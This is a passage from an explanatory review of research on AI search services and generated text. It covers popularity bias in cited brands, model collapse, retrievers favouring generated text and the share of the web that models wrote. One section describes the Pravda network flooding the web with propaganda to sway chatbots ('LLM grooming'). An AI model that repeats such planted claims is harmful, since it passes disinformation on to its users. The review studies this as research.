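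Ordinary search results also show more disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered with yes, no or a mixture. All ten ordinary results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. An AI service gives one answer, which was a clear yes or no 74% of the time. This comparison may make ordinary search look more divided than it is. If each result independently had an 80% chance of being a yes, all ten would be yes only 11% of the time, even though a clear answer would be reasonable. Researchers looking for amplification would have to check how often the AI's answer matched the majority of the results, and whether it did so when the majority was wrong.

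Services differ in how often they take a side. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption, began by agreeing or disagreeing, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

Aral and colleagues compared the meaning of whole texts and found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results in every category of query. A single model would write in a similar style even if the content varied, so they had another model rewrite a quarter of each set in a common style, and the difference remained. This supports the view that AI search narrows what people read, but less varied text doesn't necessarily favour popular claims more. The answers could also be less varied because they leave out irrelevant material.

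The most direct evidence about popularity comes from brands. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, sent 614 queries to four Chinese services (Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen) and looked for brand names in the answers and the pages they cited. Only 8.3% of the brands on the cited pages appeared in the answer. The rate was 2.1% for brands on one cited page and 59.9% for brands on 11 or more.

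A brand on at least eleven times as many pages was about 29 times as likely to appear. This suggests that the services concentrate attention on the most mentioned brands, though the top group has no upper limit on page count and may average far more than eleven pages. The relationship also held among brands with similar total mentions, so it doesn't just reflect a few pages that repeat a name many times.

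Relevance could explain much of it. For example, a page about phones may mention a bank in passing, while every page names the leading phone makers. A good answer would leave out the bank. Zhen and colleagues, who work for companies that study visibility in AI search, didn't vary the number of pages experimentally. But their result is what one would expect from the experiments in which models gave extra weight to repeated documents.

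A brand's fame outside the retrieved pages may also matter. Zhen and colleagues cite Kumar's 2026 study of English-language services, in which household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant answers, established mid-sized brands in 44% and small brands in 11%. These figures show that a service can cite obscure sites and still mostly name famous brands, but they don't separate fame from quality or include ordinary search results for comparison.

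### Where famous and little-known names come from

When an AI search service names a brand, the name can come from the pages it found or from its training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, tried to separate these two sources. They gave GPT-4o extracts from web pages and asked it to rank either well-known things, such as SUVs, or little-known ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto. They then swapped two names throughout the extracts, so that everything written about one applied to the other, and asked it to rank them again.

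| Average change in rank | Well-known | Little-known |
|---|---|---|
| After swapping two names | 2.60 places | 4.63 places |
| After shuffling the extracts | 2.30 places | 4.15 places |
| After shuffling, when told to use only the extracts | 1.52 places | 0.46 places |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o ranks famous brands largely from its training and little-known ones from the pages. The swap is weak evidence for this, because changing the order of the extracts moved the rankings almost as much, so most of the movement could be instability. The last row is more helpful, because the rankings of little-known names became very stable when GPT-4o had to rely on the extracts. This suggests that the pages gave it enough information to rank them.

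There is better evidence that training supplies some of the names. On average, 16% of the names in the rankings appeared in none of the extracts. For SUVs, that was true of Infiniti in 73% of cases and Cadillac in 58%, but of Toyota in only 6% and Honda in 3%. Training therefore made the lists broader than the pages alone would have, by adding well-known makes that the pages had left out and not just the most obvious names, which the pages nearly always contained.

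A little-known brand has less of this protection, so a few copied pages could determine what a model says about it.

### Whether flooding the web with propaganda works

The same vulnerability is central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of little-read websites that republish huge numbers of pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. It argued that the network was flooding the web to influence chatbots, a tactic known as *LLM grooming*.

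Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to say that the claims were disputed. They blamed *data voids*, subjects with little reliable coverage. If no trustworthy outlet has written about a rumour, a search for it may find only the sites that spread it.

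The two percentages aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Those prompts test how chatbots respond to people who already believe a claim or want to spread it. NewsGuard's percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will see such claims.

A false claim may need little repetition online to become an AI answer. In an example from Grossman and colleagues, an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua before the match had taken place, when there were no reliable reports of a result. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won.

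Propagandists could also combine the two methods by flooding the web with claims that reliable outlets haven't covered. The explanations suggest different remedies. If the number of copies matters most, search services should detect and discount them. If missing coverage matters more, removing 99 of 100 copies would leave the last one unopposed, and a single good article might help more. Researchers could test which matters more by varying the number of propaganda pages and the number of reliable ones separately, which neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues did.

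## Generated text returning to training data and search results

Propagandists may flood the web to influence chatbots, but ordinary users of language models also add generated text to it. A shop might ask a model for a guide to the best note-taking apps and publish the answer. If the guide recommends app A because A is already famous, publishing it adds another mention of A to the web.

That mention can affect later answers through both training and search. The main worries are that models trained on generated text will lose information about rare things, and that generated pages will displace human-written ones in search results.

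### Why rare content disappears first

Suppose an app accounts for 1% of the mentions in a model's training text. The model learns this share exactly and then writes 100 new mentions, picking each app at random in proportion to its share. The app has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting no mentions. If that happens and the next model trains only on those 100 mentions, it can't learn that the app exists, so the app can't return. An app with a 10% share would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting no mentions.

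In a larger sample of 10,000 mentions, the app with a 1% share is almost certain to appear. But anything that would appear once on average has about a 37% chance of being absent, whether the sample contains a hundred mentions or a hundred billion. If it would appear five times on average, the chance is 0.7%. Because the web mentions an enormous number of people, places and products only a few times, even a very large training collection can miss many of them.

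The same process gradually concentrates the mentions that remain. If each generation of models writes 100 mentions of the ten apps in the earlier example, the average HHI rises from 1,698 to 1,781 after one generation and to about 6,960 after 100. Eventually one app gets every mention. As Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, each item's chance of being the only one left equals its original share. So A, which started with 30% of the mentions, would have only a 30% chance of ending up with all of them, and J would have a 2% chance.

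If we repeated the process many times, A's average share would stay at 30%. The loss of rare content therefore differs from a Matthew effect, because popularity protects an item from bad luck but doesn't increase its share on average. Both effects still concentrate attention and disadvantage obscure items. The stable average also matters little in practice because, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out, developers usually care about a single sequence of models. In a single sequence, variety eventually vanishes, though nobody can predict which app will remain.

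Random loss becomes a Matthew effect if each model also increases the most popular item's share, as happens when sampling at a low temperature. Each new model would then train on the increased share and increase it further.

### Training a model on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues call this process *model collapse*. A model first loses rare content, and later its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. The main cause is random error in sampling, but a model may also be too simple to represent the data, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. These errors can add up from one generation to the next.

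To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each stretch of 64 tokens from the articles and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that collection and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well, though they kept some of what the first had learned. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

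The jackrabbits illustrate a second kind of damage. Later generations produced more of the text that the first model gave a high probability, while losing rare truths. They also added new errors, in passages that the first model would never have produced.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance fell only slightly. However, those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, which may explain part of the result. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so favours common phrasing. The experiment therefore combined random loss with some of the exaggeration that produces a Matthew effect.

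### Adding new text to the old

Developers can keep older web text when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each new generation of models only on newly generated text with training it on that text plus everything collected before. They used four small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, and a collection of simple children's stories. The models' predictions of real stories got steadily worse when generated text replaced the earlier text, but stayed as good or improved when it was added.

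Later models also had more text to train on as the collection grew, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with an equal amount of generated text. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories mattered as well as the amount of text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a statistical model that fits a line to noisy data, generates new data from that line, and repeats. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the total, so it adds 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. If the whole collection is regenerated each time but grows at the same rate, the contributions are 1/*i*, and their sum rises slowly but without limit.

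The table shows the resulting error, with the first generation's error as 1.

| Generation | Replace, same amount | Replace, growing amount | Add to the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This is good evidence against the claim that collapse is inevitable, but weaker evidence that rare content is safe. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, and stories at a kindergarten reading level contain few obscure facts to lose. Average error can also stay low while details disappear. When the researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, adding to the data greatly slowed the rise in error, but the later models still stopped generating minor features such as glasses and accessories.

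Adding text guarantees that J stays in the collection, but its share can still fall. Suppose the first 100 mentions include two of J, and nine later models each add 100 mentions without naming it. J's share then falls from 2% to 0.2%, or two mentions out of 1,000. That could matter because Churina and colleagues found that a claim's share of the training text strongly affected what small models said.

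### Mixing, filtering and checking

Later studies disagree about whether mixing real and generated text prevents collapse, partly because researchers define "collapse" differently. *Position* (2025) counted eight definitions and found that some conflict with each other. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the definitions include error that grows without limit, loss of variety, the disappearance of particular kinds of content, and a change in how much a model improves with more data.

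Under the first of these definitions, adding to the old data prevents collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which is whether a model does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. The model in the table fails that test badly. After ten generations, the collection is ten times its original size, and if all of it were natural, the error would have fallen to about 0.1 instead of rising to 1.55.

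Two teams could run the same experiment and correctly report opposite results about model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites theoretical work in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even adding data avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and the paper cites a finding that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse, but cites a proof that keeping enough real data preserves stability.

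Developers can also change how a model learns from the mixture. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that ignores words the model predicts with high confidence, because these words are more likely to come from another model. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times more generated data before they began to collapse. The method works against the pull towards common phrasing, but it delays collapse without ruling it out.

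Checking the generated text may work better than diluting it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data produced much better models than unchecked data did, and in some settings better models than the full human-written dataset. Checking can help by adding information the model didn't have, such as when a developer runs a generated program to see whether it works.

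There is no comparable test for which note-taking app is best. If the checker is another language model that is biased toward familiar answers, it might reject a correct recommendation of J and keep another recommendation of A. Verification could then protect average quality while worsening the loss of rare content.

### Whether search systems prefer generated text

Generated text returns faster through search than through training data, because a service can fetch a new page without retraining its language model. Most such services rely on a *retriever*, software that scores how well each page or passage fits a query. Older retrievers mainly count shared words, while neural retrievers compare meanings.

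Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that neural retrievers tend to rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency now called *source bias*. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that the preferences of retrievers that match words vary.

A later test suggests that the bias comes largely from how developers train neural retrievers. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with generated versions. Five had been trained on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. Each of these favoured generated text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences, and some strongly favoured human text.

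The researchers then trained three of the other retrievers on relevance examples. The table shows the share of the top five places that went to human-written passages on the MS MARCO dataset, with higher places counting for more.

| Retriever | Before relevance training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 64% | 51% |
| E5 | 55% | 48% |
| SimCSE | 69% | 47% |

This is good causal evidence, since only the training changed. Across the three retrievers and 14 datasets, 34 of the 42 results shifted towards generated text, so Huang and colleagues overstate the finding a little when they say that all three retrievers shifted consistently that way. In the other eight, the retriever had already favoured generated text and moved back towards an even split. Relevance training seems to produce a mild preference for generated text more reliably than an ever stronger one.

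Retrievers probably favor generated text because the passages people mark as relevant tend to be fluent. These passages are easier for a language model to predict than other passages and contain slightly more specific words. Generated passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to give higher scores for these features will also give higher scores to generated text. The two features correlate only weakly with retrievers' scores overall, at no more than 0.033 in either direction. But when two passages have the same meaning, even a small increase in score for fluency could decide which ranks first.

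The preference may be reasonable, because a clearly written passage can be more useful, but it would also give generated pages an advantage unrelated to their accuracy. The researchers reduced it by choosing training examples more evenly matched in style and by removing the part of the retriever's calculation that tracked style.

### A simulated search loop

A small advantage in ranking could grow if language models' answers join the pages that later answers draw on. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They started with human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four quiz datasets. Five language models, including GPT-3.5, first answered every question without search results, and the researchers added these answers to the documents. In each later round, the models answered again using the top search results, and the researchers added those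 answers too.

Adding generated documents improved search results at first. On one dataset, keyword search found a correct answer in its top five results for 82% of questions, up from 62.5%. But generated documents already made up 20% to 58% of the top five results in keyword search, and 81% to 86% with a neural retriever called BGE. After ten rounds, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written.

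The simulation's design makes that last figure hard to avoid. If five models each add one document per question in every round, ten rounds produce 50 documents written to answer that question, enough to fill all 50 places. No human writes anything new in the simulation. Even an unbiased retriever might rank a direct answer above a general article that mentions the answer in passing. The simulation therefore shows what could happen if generated answers flooded an index, but it can't show how quickly real search results would change.

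The models' accuracy stayed about the same over the ten rounds, but the chance of finding a correct answer in the top five results fell by about a fifth on two of the datasets. Chen and colleagues found that the questions had separated into two groups. Nearly all the top results for questions the models answered correctly came to contain the right answer, while almost none did for questions they got wrong. For those questions, human-written documents with the right answer fell in the ranking. By the end, hardly any answers changed from wrong to right or the reverse.

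A person who doubted one of those wrong answers and checked the search results would find the same mistake repeated. Several sources would seem to agree, although the later documents partly derived from the earlier ones. A link to the original page wouldn't reveal this dependence. Accuracy scores alone wouldn't either, because the loop preserved the models' errors without adding many new ones.

### How much of the web is generated

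Estimates of how much web text comes from language models depend on which pages researchers count. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used Open Pangram, software that looks for patterns typical of generated writing, to check English pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive and looked only at newly published English pages.

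| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
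| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |

Generated text is naturally more common among new pages than among all pages, since much of the web predates ChatGPT. But that can't explain why two studies of the same archive, a month apart, put the figure for English pages at 10% and 33%. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that their detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected for missed text and false alarms, and left out pages with very little text. These choices probably account for much of the gap, so neither figure should be treated as exact.

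The studies all find that generated text is growing and unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages containing it rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. But they also cite research by the firm Graphite in which the share among new English articles levelled off from early 2025. Both can be true because the overall share keeps rising as long as generated text is more common in new pages than in old ones.

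AI text is most common on obscure websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least central group and 11.6% of pages from the most central. The most central group includes the websites of Harvard and the European Union. The gap hardly changed when they compared pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and types of web address. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .gov and .edu.

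A search engine that favours well-linked sites should therefore return less generated text than one that also draws on sites with fewer links. Developers who give more weight to established sites in their training data would also collect less generated text, but they would lose small human-written sites that cover rare topics.

### Where model vocabulary rose on Stack Exchange

Even similar communities can differ greatly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers five days after the model's release. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) studied 3.8 million answers posted between 2019 and early 2024 on 170 other sites in the same network. Liu counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore".

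From spring 2023, these words appeared about 14% more often than expected from the earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been as common as these, and the largest rise among them was about 7%. Chance or a general change in vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

Nearly all the increase came from sites where people seldom edited their answers. Compared with ordinary words, the words rose by about 29% on the least edited third of sites and didn't rise at all on the most edited third. The pattern followed how often writers edited their own answers and also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so other people's corrections don't seem to be the reason. Writers who revise their work may be less inclined to paste in a model's answer, but Liu couldn't see who used a model.

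The study also shows that a single word can be an unreliable marker, because "delve", probably the best-known sign of ChatGPT's style, didn't become more common. Word frequencies also don't measure content, so a rise in "crucial" doesn't mean that answers recommended more popular software.

### Generated pages in AI search answers

AI search services cite AI-generated pages. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four services. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, a detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. One frequently cited site describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so the services that cited it were citing another AI system's output.

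The true share may be higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, it missed 31%. The researchers treated every article on those sites as generated but couldn't confirm that they all were.

The services differed in the same order as they had in Zhang and colleagues' audit of site popularity:

| Service | Cited pages classified as AI-generated | Median popularity rank of cited sites in the earlier audit |
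|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 713 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 1,362 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 27.8% | 3,912 |

Four services are too few to establish a pattern, and an exact match would occur by chance one time in 24. But the match is what we would expect if obscure sites publish more generated text. If they do, citing less popular sites doesn't always help little-known human writers.

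The audit can't show whether AI search favors generated text, because the researchers didn't run the same questions through ordinary search. The overall figure of 16% is within the range of estimates for the whole web, so it doesn't suggest a strong bias toward generated text. But the comparison is rough, because the services often cited government sites and scientific publishers, where generated text is probably less common.

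### Which links of the loop have been observed

For generated text to make app A more popular, several things have to happen in turn. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Link | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| People publish generated text on the web | Large samples of real pages |
| AI search services cite it | An audit of four services |
| Retrievers rank it above human text | Laboratory tests, mostly with research systems |
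| It crowds human text out of results over time | Simulation |
| Training on it makes models lose rare content | Theory and small models |
| Already popular things gain mentions because of it | No direct measurement |

The last link matters most for the Matthew effect, but it is hard to study because generated pages rarely carry a label. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages that their detector had flagged, and none disclosed the use of AI. A researcher would also need to know what people would have written without a model. The closest experiment added model-written papers to the pool of papers to cite, but it was entirely simulated.

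### Whether knowledge becomes narrower

Some researchers worry that model collapse could narrow what people know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes this continuous narrowing of ideas as *knowledge collapse*. It could also happen without retraining, if people stop looking for things that models leave out.

Suppose 1,000 people each learn one way of organising their notes by searching widely. Ten common methods account for 70% of what they find, and 100 rare methods account for 0.3% each. On average, three people learn each rare method, and the chance that nobody learns a particular one is about 5%. If 800 of these people instead ask a language model that mentions only the common methods, that chance rises to 55%, because only 200 people still search widely.

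If the 800 people used ten different models instead, and each model covered a different tenth of the rare methods in proportion to their overall share, the chance would fall back to about 5%. So variety between models could prevent the loss even if every model were narrow. But the example assumes that the models omit different things. Real models from different companies recognise many of the same names and often favour the same papers, which would make this protection much weaker. The example also assumes that nobody asks a follow-up question or invents a new method.

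Measurements of real text give mixed results. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted web pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were. The whole sample of new pages was also more alike in months with more AI text. The researchers found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style, although most Americans they surveyed believed that both had declined.

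The greater similarity may partly reflect what people use AI to write. If they use it mainly for marketing pages, those pages would resemble one another whoever wrote them. Text length can also distort measures of similarity. Liu reports that in earlier work on Stack Exchange, technical sites seemed to become more uniform after ChatGPT's release only because their answers had grown longer.

The tone of the pages may matter more for recommendations. Dolezal and colleagues gave AI-generated or AI-assisted pages an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. If AI-written pages praise nearly everything they mention, counting favourable mentions of an app becomes a poorer way to judge it, even if the pages are accurate and name a wide range of apps.

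News may be an exception to the narrowing. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that articles AI produces by imitation can make coverage more varied in meaning. But if those articles omit their sources, a reader or a language model will find it harder to tell that several of them are based on the same report.
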